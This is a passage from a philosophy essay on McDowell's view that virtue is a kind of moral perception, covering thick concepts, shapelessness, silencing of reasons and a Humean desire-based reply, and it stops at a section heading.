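The example gives less support to the claim that seeing requires caring. It suggests that a pupil must share other people's sense of what counts as going on in the same way, but he can have that sense and still find arithmetic boring. The background that children need in order to learn "cruel" may well include feelings for other people, as Cavell's list implies, but that would have to follow from something about cruelty, because it doesn't follow from anything about adding two. The example also doesn't show that moral principles are impossible. A utilitarian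 could accept all of it and still say that we should do whatever produces the most happiness. McDowell suggests in a footnote that utilitarianism attracts people as a refuge from vertigo, but even if he is right, that is not a reason to think utilitarianism is false.

### Good people and their rules

An obvious objection to uncodifiability is that good people rely on rules all the time. A decent lodger doesn't read his landlady's letters. He doesn't need to look at each envelope and see the particular reasons not to open it, and we would think less of him if he did.

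McDowell can accept most of this. He denies that mechanically applying a set of rules would yield everything a good person would judge right. A rule about letters that has no exceptions wouldn't provide a code for the rest of life. His view also gives a reason for having rules, though he doesn't draw this conclusion. He says that selfish fantasy distorts our vision, and that anyone aware of this will be slow to feel confident of having got things right. A doctor falling in love with a patient has good reason to trust the rule against relationships with patients over her sense that her case is different.

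Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, points out that there can be true principles that allow exceptions, of the form "all else equal, acts of this kind are cruel", even if the various kinds have nothing else in common. For example, all else equal, it is cruel to humiliate someone or to hurt an animal for fun. A patient observer could write out a long list of such principles.

Whether a virtue can be codified also depends on how much McDowell includes in the idea of a virtue. His kind person must recognise rights, dangers and everything else that might matter, so a code for kindness would have to cover the whole of life. If kindness is only a concern for other people's feelings, much of it might fit into the single rule that the distress an act would cause always counts against it. Fairness would have its own rule about rights. But these rules wouldn't settle what the manager with one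 free week in August should do when they conflict, and Wallace thought that judgement is needed there.

If Vera copied out all the rules the villagers give their children, her predictions would improve. But she would still have to tell when other things aren't equal and know what the villagers count as humiliating someone. McDowell remarks in a footnote that any general formula will contain words that produce their own hard cases.

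### What cruel acts have in common

McDowell wrote the 1981 paper against non-cognitivists, who treat moral judgements as expressions of an attitude. Words such as "cruel", "generous" and "lewd" are awkward for them because they seem to describe an act and evaluate it at once. Philosophers now call the concepts behind such words thick, a term from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), and call concepts such as "good" and "wrong" thin. A common non-cognitivist account divides a thick concept into a description and an attitude. To call an act cruel would then be to say that it has a certain feature, which anyone could detect, and to express disapproval of it. As Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, non-cognitivists infer that a person could master such a word independently of the evaluation.

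McDowell tests this inference on an outsider, and Blomberg (2007) reconstructs his reasoning in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*. If "cruel" divides into a neutral description and an attitude, Vera could find the feature the villagers respond to and use it to classify new acts, without sharing their disapproval or even trying to make sense of it. But it is hard to believe that she could do this for every such word, so at least some of them don't divide this way.

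Two acts can't differ in cruelty without differing in some other way. If one joke was cruel and another wasn't, the jokes must have differed in their words, their audience, or the person they were about. McDowell accepts this but denies that all cruel acts must therefore share some other feature. The features that make an act cruel may vary so much from act to act that cruel acts have nothing in common except being cruel. Philosophers call this idea shapelessness.

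Margaret Little's examples of cruelty, which Väyrynen quotes, are kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. If Vera writes "causes pain" at the top of her list, she will wrongly include a doctor performing a spinal tap. If she writes "intends to hurt", she will leave out the forgotten invitation. In Simon Kirchin's example, the verdict changes as details are added. Refusing chocolate to a small child who desperately wants it might be cruel, but it might be kind if the aim is to save her teeth. If someone else has just hurt her feelings, letting her have some might be kinder still.

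A non-cognitivist could stop looking for the common feature and say that some thick words express only an attitude. McDowell objects that if nothing guides people in using a word, it is unclear why we should call their use of it applying a concept to something rather than "a kind of sounding off".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains that the argument affects any theory on which a thick word applies to exactly the same things as some neutral description. It doesn't affect a theory on which "cruel" means, in part, "bad", and badness is a real property that helps to determine which acts are cruel. On such a theory, Vera would fail because she had no grasp of badness, even in imagination, which would make her a very strange person.

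The argument depends on the claim that Vera would fail, which McDowell supports with a thought experiment rather than evidence. Blomberg thinks that those who say she would succeed have more to prove, because they must claim that she could master every thick word, while McDowell needs only one that she couldn't. Still, he judges the argument "remarkably weak" for one that philosophers invoke so often. He also reports Gerald Lang's objection that the number series undermines it. Suppose that all two hundred acts the villagers have called "cruel" share one plain feature. By Wittgenstein's reasoning, this wouldn't guarantee that Vera would go on as they do, so a mistake at case 201 wouldn't show that the acts had no such feature in common.

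### Blackburn's reply

Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, replied to McDowell in the same 1981 volume. He accepted that an outsider might be unable to master some words, and said there was "no a priori reason to expect there to be a unifying feature". But he denied that non-cognitivists need such a feature.

"Funny", which he later used as an example of a shapeless concept, illustrates the reply. People laugh at puns, at a dignified man slipping over and at a badly timed silence. Someone with no sense of humour would struggle to predict what will make a room laugh, and describing what funny things have in common wouldn't help her much. The natural conclusion is that very different things cause the same reaction in us. If disapproval of cruelty works the same way, a non-cognitivist should expect Vera's failure.

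Blackburn also has an answer to the charge of sounding off. According to Blomberg, he thinks that consistency in ethics requires us to worry if we react differently to two cases and can't point to any difference between them, but doesn't require everything we disapprove of to form one kind. A villager who calls one teacher cruel for reading out the marks, but doesn't object when another does so, ought to be able to say what was different. Perhaps the second class had asked to hear them. She can do this without a general account of cruelty.

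So McDowell and Blackburn can agree that someone who lacks the villagers' reactions will find it hard to follow their use of some words. They disagree about whether the reaction is a way of detecting something. Vera's failure is compatible with both views.

Blackburn, however, thinks "cruel" differs from "funny". He holds that most thick words have a fairly clear descriptive side. We usually approve of courageous people for overcoming dangers that would daunt others, and criticize niggardly people for being too careful with money. Words with a pattern are also easier to teach, so we should expect most of our moral words to have one. If he is right, Vera's notebook might serve her quite well after all.

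### Does "cruel" have a pattern?

Some evidence supports Blackburn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* observes that a selfish act clearly seems to require giving oneself some kind of priority over others, and a generous one giving away something of one's own. These conditions are only partial, since people put themselves first in many harmless ways. How much offence a remark must cause to count as rude also seems to vary with the occasion. But an outsider who knew such conditions could still rule out many acts. Against Blackburn, philosophers have a poor record of completing such definitions without using the word itself or a close relative.

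That record might show only that the pattern isn't part of the word's meaning. The entry compares water, which people recognised and talked about for centuries before anyone discovered that it is H2O. Cruel acts might likewise share an underlying feature that no villager could state and that only a long investigation would reveal. Someone who found it could then tell cruel acts from others, as a chemist tells water from gin, whether or not she shared the villagers' concerns. Nobody has found such a feature or shown that there isn't one. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and says that McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it.

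Väyrynen's main objection is that shapelessness, if it exists, isn't special to moral words. Philosophers have notoriously struggled to define "horse" or "red" without relying on those concepts. The same is true of "painful", which isn't an evaluative word. Some concepts in biology also seem to pick out structures that stay the same while the processes underneath them change. So even if Vera couldn't learn "cruel" from descriptions that leave cruelty out, the explanation may have nothing to do with evaluation. Väyrynen concludes that the argument could show at most that being cruel isn't reducible to something that doesn't involve cruelty.

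This wouldn't trouble McDowell, who thinks that even adding two depends on taking part in a practice. Väyrynen grants the point for the sake of argument but replies that shapelessness has no dramatic consequences in these other areas, so it is unclear why it should refute non-cognitivism. His objection counts equally against using the outsider to show that understanding requires concern. A person may have to see some horses, and have someone point them out, before she can recognise one, but she doesn't have to be fond of them.

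"Painful" is a more interesting comparison, because someone who had never felt pain plausibly wouldn't fully understand the word. If Little is right that a person must care in order to understand moral concepts for himself, "cruel" is like "painful" in this respect. Shapelessness can't show whether she is right, since "horse" would be shapeless too. Jonathan Dancy has even argued that a creature could master a shapeless concept without any rule, drawing on models of learning in networks and on theories that we classify things by their likeness to typical examples.

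### Understanding without joining

R. M. Hare, another non-cognitivist, thought an outsider could work out how others would apply a moral word to new cases. In *Sorting Out Ethics* (1997), he imagines a hard-bitten person who can recognise the qualities that others call kind but doesn't value them. This outsider then meets someone whose qualities are slightly different but very similar. Hare sees no difficulty in the outsider predicting that people who value kindness will call the new person kind too.

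Hare assumes that the hard-bitten person can tell which qualities are very similar, but the odd pupil also thought that 1004 was very similar to what had gone before. The question is whether an outsider can judge similarity in kindness, and as Blomberg points out, Hare takes for granted that there is a neutral description to extend. Hare also attributes to his opponents the view that an outsider must share the community's values, which neither McDowell nor Williams held. McDowell says in the 1981 paper that there "need be no difficulty" about predicting a word's use without sharing the admiration it expresses. He expects an outsider to fail if they don't even try to make sense of that admiration.

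Williams describes an observer who can learn to anticipate how people use a thick word without holding their values, but she has to "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an anthropologist studying a community that prizes chastity. To predict what its members will call chaste, she must imagine accepting their sexual morality.

Suppose Vera starts asking the villagers what they find so bad about the acts in her notebook. She still doesn't mind cruelty, but when she hears about the night before the wedding, she can now think about it from the brother's side. He can do nothing with the information, his father is no longer there to argue with, and he will remember it at the altar. She correctly predicts that people will call it cruel.

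Blomberg complains that no one has explained the difference between accepting a word's evaluation and merely grasping its point in imagination. If there is no difference, then Vera has come to share the villagers' values. But there seems to be one, because people who reject a set of values often know very well how others apply them. Someone raised in a strict chapel who left long ago can usually tell which jokes her aunt will call blasphemous, and she may enjoy those jokes herself.

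This woman once shared her aunt's outlook, though, and Williams thought that a person who leaves an outlook could lose its concepts. He imagines a "hypertraditional" society whose members use only thick concepts and never ask whether they should. A member who starts to ask this may stop using the old concepts, and then she loses the knowledge she had through them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that she may still have a concept she has set aside as no longer useful. If she can keep it without the values that used to go with it, those values weren't essential to having it.

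In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell says that we understand a virtuous person's outlook "essentially from within", but he concedes in note 33 that an outsider could understand it if their own way of thinking has "a sufficient affinity" with it.

How much McDowell concedes here depends on what the affinity is, which he doesn't say. It may be an affinity between concerns. Vera doesn't mind cruelty in general, but she would hate to hear such a thing on the eve of her own wedding, and perhaps she has a brother. If that is how she follows the villagers, understanding what they see requires a concern comparable to theirs, though not the same one. This is much weaker than saying that only a kind person can see what kindness requires. It would still exclude someone who had never cared about anybody, unless caring about himself were close enough. But if the affinity can be knowing a great deal about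 how people like the villagers think, McDowell has conceded almost everything in the note, because an indifferent person could know that.

The identity claim is compatible with either reading. Vera isn't moved, so in McDowell's sense she doesn't see the brother's situation as salient and only understands that the villagers do. But she has picked out the same fact as they have, and for the same reasons. She lacks the inclination to act on it, and Foot would have described this as not caring.

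Vera may also differ from McDowell's good person in another way. The good person gets things right, whereas Vera is trying to match her neighbours, who can be wrong. Väyrynen notices this difference but sets it aside by assuming that the insiders apply their words correctly. Suppose that people in the village chain their dogs outside all winter and nobody calls it cruel, although they would immediately call it cruel if anyone did it to a horse. Vera will correctly predict that they won't call chaining the dogs cruel, but she can't tell from this whether it is cruel.

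But she can still notice the inconsistency. By Blackburn's standard, the villagers owe her an explanation of how the dog and the horse differ, and they may answer that she doesn't see the difference. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn objects that McDowell's theory makes this answer too easy. He gives the example of a boarding-school bully who "just sees" that a shy newcomer is a fit target for teasing. If moral judgement is a kind of perception, Blackburn argues, the bully can dismiss his critics as blind.

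Ross and Turner (2005), in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency*, defend McDowell here, although they mostly side with Blackburn's non-cognitivism. McDowell and Blackburn both think that upbringing shapes a person's moral responses and that further training can change them. On McDowell's view, what people see depends on what they have learned to see, much as people learn to hear jazz as more than noise. So neither the bully nor the villagers have reason to assume that the other side is the blind one. The villagers would have to look at the dog again, and Vera's question might make them do it, even though she doesn't mind what happens to the dog.

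## A soldier and a shopkeeper: does virtue silence other reasons?

Vera could tell what mattered on the eve of the wedding, but it didn't move her. McDowell's virtuous person is at the other extreme: what matters moves her to act, and considerations against acting have no pull on her at all. McDowell illustrates this with courage. Suppose a soldier is holding a bridge while the last families leave a town. Shells have begun to fall, and he could slip away unnoticed along the riverbank. If he is courageous, the families' need to cross silences the risk to life and limb, which, McDowell says, "is not seen as any reason for removing himself".

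McDowell doesn't mean that the soldier is unaware of the danger or doesn't mind dying. He notes that Aristotle was anxious to prevent this misunderstanding. In the chapter he cites, Aristotle says that death pains a good man all the more because his life is so well worth living. The danger can still be an excellent reason for the soldier to keep his head down, but it isn't a reason to leave, not even a weak one that the families' need outweighs. Someone who rents a cheap flat far from her work has an outweighed reason against it, the long commute, and she feels its force every morning on the bus. On McDowell's view, the danger has no such force for the courageous soldier as a reason to leave.

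### Why not weigh the danger?

McDowell rejects the simpler account, on which the soldier weighs the danger against the families' need and finds the need much greater, because he thinks it would erase Aristotle's distinction between virtue and continence. If the soldier gives the danger some weight as a reason to run away, McDowell sees no reason not to picture him as feeling an equally strong inclination to run. He stays because his inclination to stay is stronger, but someone who feels an inclination to run and overcomes it is continent. As long as his inclinations match the weights, he will do what he judges best, and there seems to be nothing more to ask of a virtuous person. At most, the courageous soldier would have an easier time than the continent one. If the danger is instead silenced, the courageous soldier sees no reason to run and has no inclination to overcome, so he differs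 in kind from the continent soldier.

This argument treats the weight a person gives to a reason as an inclination he feels, but people often weigh reasons without any struggle. A woman choosing between two hotels may count the price of the better one against it, decide that the view is worth the money, and book it without feeling torn. Even if every reason with some weight brought some inclination, the two soldiers would still differ. The continent soldier struggles because his urge to run is much stronger than he thinks the danger deserves, while the courageous soldier's fear is in proportion to the danger. McDowell could answer that a man with a proportionate urge to run still has an urge to overcome, and that Aristotle's virtuous person has none. But then silencing is only as plausible as the idea that a virtuous person never has anything to overcome.

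*Virtuous Construal* (Vigani 2019) sets out a further argument of McDowell's, about incontinence. The bookkeeper who decides that she ought to own up to her mistake, and then keeps quiet, doesn't doubt her decision. If she had reached it by weighing, her wish to avoid a scene would already have been counted against owning up and outweighed. McDowell can't see how the wish could still tempt her without also making her reconsider. But weighing a reason doesn't seem to stop it from motivating us. A man who decides on Monday, after considering everything, to have a tooth out on Thursday may be just as frightened on Wednesday night without reconsidering.

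The danger still matters on McDowell's view, because its gravity helps settle whether courage requires the soldier to face it. If he were guarding a crate of boots, the same shelling might mean that he ought to leave. A critic may suspect that McDowell has brought weighing back under another name. McDowell has to reply that the danger helps determine whether courage requires the soldier to stay, but that once it does, the danger gives him no reason to leave. Court rulings work somewhat like this. A judge may consider a landlord's losses in deciding whether a tenant can stay, but once she has ruled that the tenant can, those losses give the landlord no reason to change the locks.

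Unlike a judge, who rules once, the soldier faces a situation that changes by the minute. If the shelling gets much heavier, or the last family has crossed, staying may be foolhardy. So he has to keep track of the danger even while it gives him no reason to leave, in order to notice when it does. This is possible, but it makes silencing hard to tell from outweighing by what people do. A soldier who correctly weighed the danger against his reasons to stay would stay through the same shelling and leave at the same moment. The two would differ only in whether the danger tempts them while they stay, and in whether they think they have any reason to leave.

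### The shopkeeper

Jeffrey Seidman (2005) distinguished two kinds of silencing: motivational, in which a virtuous person isn't tempted to act wrongly, and rational, in which he doesn't believe he has any reason to. McDowell describes both. Ruparelia (2020), in *Virtue, Silencing, and Perception*, recounts McDowell's example of a man who has the chance to sleep with his friend's wife. The man has ordinary sexual desires and would happily act on them in other circumstances. But he sees clearly that he mustn't here, so the prospect doesn't tempt him, and he doesn't count the pleasure as any reason to go ahead.

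Each kind of silencing can occur without the other. A man who has given up smoking may be convinced that he has no reason to smoke and still badly want a cigarette. Another may think a cigarette would be very pleasant, count that as a reason to smoke, and yet feel no urge to light one.

Seidman accepts that a virtuous person isn't tempted to act wrongly, but he thinks McDowell's claims about rational silencing are true in only a small class of cases. A plausible example is a chess player who could win by moving a bishop while her opponent is out of the room, because winning that way would give her nothing she wanted from winning.

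Seidman's main example against McDowell is a shopkeeper facing bankruptcy. The shop supports his family and he has struggled to keep it going, but he lets it close because he could save it only by dishonest means. McDowell has to say that this isn't a genuine loss. In a 1980 essay on Aristotle, which Vigani quotes, he says that "no sacrifice necessitated by the life of excellence" can count as one. He infers this from silencing. To lose something, in the relevant sense, is to go without what one had reason to secure, and the shopkeeper had no reason to act dishonestly, which was the only way to secure the shop.

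Seidman replies that if losing the shop doesn't matter to the shopkeeper, it makes no sense that he fought so hard to keep it. Seidman also finds it hardly tenable that the shop stopped mattering on the day he ran out of honest ways to save it. The shopkeeper does think that becoming dishonest would be worse than losing the shop, but, as Seidman puts it, "the lesser of two losses is still a loss". There may also be tragic cases, in which a person has no acceptable option, and Ruparelia notes that Seidman treats these as an exception to the claim that a virtuous person suffers no loss. The shopkeeper isn't in that position, because he can close the shop, but he has plainly lost something.

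It is less clear that Seidman's example refutes rational silencing. McDowell argues that because the shopkeeper had no reason to cheat, he has lost nothing. We could argue in the other direction that because he has lost something, he had some reason to cheat. Both arguments assume that anything worth having gives a person a reason to take whatever steps would get it. This may be false. A referee whose daughter is playing may badly want her team to win, and winning would be good for her. But this gives him no reason at all to award them a penalty, not even a small one that the rules of the game outweigh.

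### The wrong ideal

Simon Blackburn, the non-cognitivist who had answered McDowell's argument about shapeless concepts, objects in *Ruling Passions* to the idea that a virtuous person is never even tempted. He thinks it suggests a "god-like nature" that "belongs to nobody". McDowell replies that he is describing genuine virtue, that idealisation needs no apology, and that the best we usually meet is virtue mixed with continence.

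A more serious objection is that nobody should want to be like this. Rosalind Hursthouse, a virtue ethicist who otherwise has some sympathy for McDowell's view, finds his claims about loss too close to Stoicism, the ancient philosophy that held virtue to be the only real good. She objects to the idea that a person's life, health or loved ones could altogether cease to give him reasons. She also argues that virtue ethics doesn't need a special sense of words such as "enjoyable" that only virtuous people understand.

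Baxley, in *The price of virtue*, argues that virtue can require sacrifice and that a wise person recognises this. In one of her examples, a loyal son turns down an attractive job to look after an ailing parent. She thinks his career still gives him a reason to take the job, though his parent's need outweighs it, and that he may rightly feel pained at what he is giving up. Someone without feelings or appetites might see no reason to take the job, but Baxley thinks McDowell's ideal is the wrong one for the rest of us, not merely one we will fall short of. The son's case supports her. If he told his parent that he had given up nothing by staying, he would be either lying or strangely indifferent to his own life, and neither would make him a better son.

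### The dropped bill

Vigani thinks these critics have exaggerated how much silencing is supposed to cover. McDowell claims only that a virtuous person reliably experiences it where virtue clearly requires something. In other situations, she can weigh reasons as other people do, for example by listing them when she chooses between two good schools for her son.

Vigani also confines silencing to reasoning about what to do. She points out that McDowell, following Aristotle, recognises that something can be worthwhile because it is noble, useful or pleasant. A virtuous person lets what is noble settle how to act, but she can admit that her life has become worse in other ways. So the shopkeeper can mourn his shop, and he can be angry about the recession or the corrupt developer who put him in this position. But he won't be angry that he had to act honestly, and his grief isn't a sign that he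 sees some reason to have cheated. According to Vigani, he worked so hard because the shop was a good thing to spend his life on as long as he could run it honestly, and leaving cash sales off his tax return was never among the options. Similarly, the referee can be miserable about his daughter's defeat without thinking that he had any reason to prevent it.

Her other reply is that silencing isn't peculiar to virtuous people. Most people left alone in a friend's kitchen don't have to resist a temptation to go through her handbag, because the idea doesn't occur to them. Vigani uses another example to show that vicious people may have the same experience. A man drops a hundred-dollar bill on the pavement without noticing. A virtuous woman behind him picks it up and returns it, while a vicious woman would pocket it and walk on. Neither struggles, and if someone suggested that either do what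 the other did, she would probably ask why in the world she would do that. The virtuous woman differs in that she reliably gets it right, so an absence of inner conflict is no evidence that a person sees a case correctly. The boarding-school bully who "just sees" that a newcomer is a fit target may be equally untroubled.

Vigani also uses the dropped bill to explain what the salient fact is, which McDowell leaves unclear. It can't simply be a feature of the situation, she argues, because the same feature can support opposite actions. The truth of a claim is usually a reason to say it, but when a reporter confronts a politician with incriminating photographs, it may be a reason to lie. Owing my sister money may be a reason to pay her, or a reason to hide the cash in my wallet from her. The salient fact also can't be that the money should go back to its owner. It is supposed to engage a concern,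 and the woman's concern for other people's property has already been engaged by the time she concludes that she should return the money.

*Virtuous Construal* instead treats salience as a way of construing the whole situation. The virtuous woman sees an occasion to help, and the vicious woman sees an occasion to get richer. Vigani takes the idea of construal from psychology. People sort what they perceive with mental patterns called schemas, which affect both what they notice and how they classify it. For example, people with a deep fear of rejection tend to take a partner's ambiguous behaviour as rejection and then become hostile. A person's conception of how to live is a large, complicated schema formed by her upbringing. Taking other people's property has no place in the virtuous woman's ideas about how to acquire things, so the dropped bill doesn't strike her as an opportunity, though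 she knows a thief would see it as one.

A continent woman has mostly the same schemas, but taking what isn't hers has at least a marginal place in them, so she feels the attraction of both construals. On Vigani's account, she struggles over what sort of occasion this is, which determines which reasons she has access to, rather than over how much weight to give each reason. Bakhurst similarly describes moral conflict, on McDowell's view, as a tension between different ways of construing the facts. An incontinent woman, Vigani suggests, dwells longer on the wrong construal, or cares less centrally about the things that would help her resist it. Vigani calls construals subjective because they depend on the person's psychology, but she thinks that one construal is correct where virtue clearly requires something. She doesn't claim that this is what McDowell meant by salience, since she remains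 unsure what he meant.

This is a clear improvement on talk of clouded vision, and it makes silencing look like an ordinary fact about people. But the dropped bill is an unusually favourable example. An honest person never regards a stranger's money as hers for the taking, so it is easy to believe that this construal doesn't occur to her. But any sensible person construes a riverbank under shellfire as "a place to get out of", and a courageous soldier will have done so many times. Vigani says that a schema is more likely to come into play the more it resembles the features a person is attending to. Falling shells resemble this schema very closely, and the soldier has to attend to them if he is to notice when courage no longer requires him to stay. Perhaps his training and the sight of the families keep the thought away, but the psychology Vigani draws on gives no reason to expect it.

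### If virtue can cost something

Vigani, Baxley and Seidman each defend some version of a middle position, on which a virtuous person can lose something by acting well, and can know it, but isn't tempted to act otherwise. Haug (2022) argues in *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* that such positions are unstable. He agrees with the critics that McDowell's ideal is wrong for human beings. But he thinks McDowell was right that only silencing can make virtue differ in kind from continence, which Haug calls self-control.

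Haug accuses Vigani of inconsistency. For the shopkeeper's grief to be reasonable, and not just understandable, closing the shop must be a genuine loss. But if only acting nobly is to matter to him, closing it can't be a genuine loss. This objection depends heavily on the word "genuine". McDowell does say that sacrifices made for virtue aren't genuine losses, and it is hard to see how he can also say that they make a life less desirable in some respect. But Vigani says that she isn't trying to defend his use of the word "loss". She can drop that usage and say that the shopkeeper really lost something and that this gave him no reason to cheat. The referee's case suggests that these two claims are consistent.

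Haug's argument about feelings is harder to answer. In an example he discusses from Marcia Baron, a man comes upon an accident in which his wife is in pain but not in danger, and a stranger will die unless someone helps at once. Virtue clearly requires him to help the stranger first. Haug thinks he may still be distressed, even angry, at having to leave his wife in pain. Baxley and Susan Stark, another critic of McDowell, would agree, but would say that a virtuous man wouldn't be inclined to go to her.

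To make room for this, Stark and Baxley each reject a kind of internalism. Stark denies that whatever justifies a feeling must also move a virtuous person to act, so the man can have a reason to be distressed without being moved to go. Baxley denies that people must be at least somewhat motivated to do what they judge they have a reason to do, so the man can recognise the value of going without wanting to go. Haug grants both points but replies that a link can be strong without being necessary. He cites reviews of psychological research according to which emotions prepare people to act on whatever is causing them. If the man is distressed about his wife's pain, he will very probably want to relieve it.

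The best part of Haug's argument is his reply to the objection that a virtuous man would have trained himself out of this. We would ordinarily think less of a husband who saw that his wife was hurt and felt no urge to go to her. That urge is part of what makes him a good husband, and he can't stop feeling it just because a stranger needs him more. Nor could he have practised for this, since such accidents are rare. So the virtuous man wants to go to his wife but helps the stranger instead, much as a continent man would.

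Haug finds the same instability in Baxley's account of temperance. Baxley says that a temperate woman can see that a third cold, dry martini would be delicious without wanting it. Haug answers that people who judge something delicious usually want it. Baxley explains that this woman doesn't because she knows there is ultimately no pleasure in acting against virtue. But if there is no pleasure in it, the woman gives up nothing by refusing, and Baxley has returned to McDowell's view.

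The research Haug cites is about people in general, so it can't show what an exceptionally good person would feel, though it does make it reasonable to ask why she should be so different. His argument also applies better to some cases than to others. Someone can be distressed and want the cause to go away without feeling drawn to every means of removing it. A mother whose child needs a kidney may be desperate to find one but feel no inclination to steal one, because her horror at the act is enough to keep it from attracting her. The shopkeeper may feel the same way about fiddling the accounts, and a loyal friend may feel the same way about sleeping with a friend's wife.

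Going to one's injured wife, by contrast, is a loving thing to do, and only the presence of the stranger makes it wrong. Getting away from shellfire is sensible unless a crossing has to be held, and going to a party is harmless fun unless a friend is in trouble. Silencing is therefore easiest to believe in when the act itself would repel a good person, and hardest when she would normally be right to do it. McDowell's soldier and partygoer are both cases of the second kind.

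The husband at the accident sees that the stranger's need is the one to act on, and he acts on it while longing to go to his wife. If he felt no pull towards her, we would be more inclined to think he had missed something. So inner conflict needn't be a sign that someone sees the situation less clearly. McDowell has to assume that it is when he denies that continent people ever fully share the virtuous person's view. In at least some cases, a continent person may see everything a virtuous person sees, so seeing it can't depend on being free from inner conflict. It might still depend on concern, which the husband has for both of the injured people.

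Haug concludes that, without silencing, the difference between virtue and continence is at most one of degree. He mentions Geoffrey Scarre's suggestion that virtue is continence that has matured with practice and habit. On that view, the bookkeeper could become virtuous gradually, as she finds it a little easier to own up to each mistake.

### Salience without silencing

McDowell defined salience in terms of silencing. If good people can see which fact to act on while other reasons still attract them, he needs another explanation of salience and another argument that to see a salient fact is to be moved by it.

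The identity claim could survive. Its defender can say that a fact is salient for someone when she sees it as the one to act on, whatever the reasons against doing so, and that seeing it this way already involves being moved by it. The husband fits this description, since both the stranger's need and his wife's pain move him. The claim even becomes easier to defend against some examples, because its defender no longer has to say that the incontinent bookkeeper's view is clouded. The unfair treatment of the trainee stands out to the bookkeeper and moves her, but her wish to avoid a scene moves her more.

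To accept this, McDowell would have to give up his claim that virtue is a sensitivity, because the virtuous bookkeeper would need something besides her view of the situation. Perhaps she cares more about the trainee, or minds a scene less.

The new argument the identity claim needs is also hard to find among McDowell's critics and defenders. If Baxley is right that a woman can recognise a martini as worth having and not want it at all, recognising that something is worth having doesn't always move a person. The identity claim could still be true of the fact a person sees as the one to act on, but its defender would have to explain why that fact is special. Haug thinks that what people value does usually move them, but he treats this as a contingent fact about human emotions, which a Humean could accept.

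On Vigani's account, seeing and being moved are separate steps. The virtuous woman first construes the dropped bill as an occasion to help, and this construal then engages her concern. A defender of the identity claim might reply that the schemas behind the construal are partly emotional, as *Virtuous Construal* allows, so someone who cared about nobody might never see the bill that way. But that would only make concern part of what leads her to see the bill as she does. The attention claim already gives concern that role, and it doesn't require silencing. A bored shop assistant who has handed back many dropped gloves and purses may classify the bill just as quickly, and call out to the man without caring whether he gets it.

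## An injured pedestrian: desire as the explanation of moral noticing

Humeans can readily accept that concern leads people to see a dropped bill as an occasion to help, because they think concern is a desire, and desires often affect what people notice. Neil Sinhababu, who defends the Humean view, thinks desire explains everything McDowell noticed about good people. McDowell thought it highly implausible that all of a good person's concerns are like hunger. Sinhababu replies in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons* (2016) by comparing kindness with hunger in detail.

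### Strawberries and a broken leg

Suppose a car has hit a man crossing the road, and he is lying by the kerb with a broken leg. Ines, who is kind, sees him from the pavement. Further along the street, a hungry woman sees a stall selling ripe strawberries.

The hungry woman's attention goes to the strawberries, and she quickly thinks of buying some. If she has no cash, she looks for a way to get it. Ines's attention goes to the man. She thinks of calling an ambulance, and if she has no phone she looks around for one. Neither woman notices whether birds are singing. Someone who has just had lunch might ignore the strawberries or wonder how they evolved, and a callous person might ignore the man or consider robbing him.

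The two women's feelings are also alike. A slow queue makes the hungry woman impatient, and Ines is impatient while her phone starts up. Both respond to vividness. Strawberries in plain view tempt the hungry woman more than strawberries in a closed box. Hearing the man moan affects Ines more than seeing him moan behind a window would, even if she already knows how badly hurt he is. Vividness makes little difference to people who are full or callous.

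Sinhababu considers differences between kindness and hunger that McDowell's defenders might point to. Ines would be relieved to learn that the man was only an actor, while the hungry woman would be disappointed to learn that the strawberries were wax. And a hungry person would happily create strawberries in order to eat them, but no kind person creates suffering in order to relieve it. Sinhababu explains these differences by treating kindness as an aversion to suffering, and aversions belong to the same family as desires. A fear of snakes also grabs a person's attention, produces strong feelings and gets worse when the snake is close. A third difference is that eating stops hunger, whereas nothing so definite stops kindness. But some desires are like kindness in this respect, since chess players who have just won still want to win their next game.

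He also argues from simplicity. McDowell needs desire to explain hunger and a special perceptual capacity to explain kindness, while a Humean explains both with desire. If desire accounts for the whole experience of noticing an injured man, we have no reason to believe in the extra capacity.

The likeness between the two women supports the Humean less than Sinhababu suggests. McDowell never claimed that a virtuous person notices things coolly. If to see the man's injury as salient is already to be moved by it, Ines will naturally fix on him and fret about her phone. Sinhababu says McDowell's capacity doesn't include desire, but McDowell allowed that a good person's conception of how to live is something like a desire, and denied that anyone could separate it from her way of seeing particular cases. So the Humean has to rely mainly on the simplicity argument, which succeeds only if an ordinary,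 separable desire can explain the two things McDowell thought it couldn't, uncodifiability and silencing.

### Many desires and no code

McDowell asked the Humean to say which desire is at work in a virtuous person, and thought no one could do so without describing how she sees particular cases. Sinhababu answers that a great many desires are at work. People want all sorts of morally significant things to happen, and they also care about their own part in them. It matters to Ines that the man gets help, and it would matter to her in a different way if she had been driving the car.

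Sinhababu compares kindness with sexual attraction. People want their lovers to have many physical and psychological qualities, and these wants often conflict. He says he couldn't write down rules that ranked everyone's desirability to him. He thinks it is similarly hard to say in general what makes food delicious or art beautiful. Nobody concludes that attraction must be something other than desire, so the lack of a code for kindness doesn't show that kindness is something other than desire.

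McDowell also used the example of the pupil who adds two to ask how a virtuous person can go on in the same way from case to case. Sinhababu replies that desires produce regular behaviour even in people who disapprove of it. A man who puts off his tax return every year is predictable even if he hates himself for it. If a stable desire can explain his procrastination, it can also explain why someone is consistently kind.

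This is a strong reply to the demand that the Humean name the desire. A woman who can't say what attracts her in men without mentioning particular men still has desires. But McDowell wanted to explain more than steadiness. The virtuous person is supposed to get cases right, and the bully who enjoys teasing newcomers is steady too. Sinhababu agrees that morality is objective and that moral beliefs can be true or false. He says desires can match the moral facts in their own way, as when suffering ought to end and someone wants it to end. But nothing about the desire itself makes it match. McDowell's sensitivity was meant to explain both why a kind person acts as she does and why she is right. A Humean explains her acts by her desires and needs a separate moral theory to explain why those desires are the right ones to have.

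### Not weighing what one won't do

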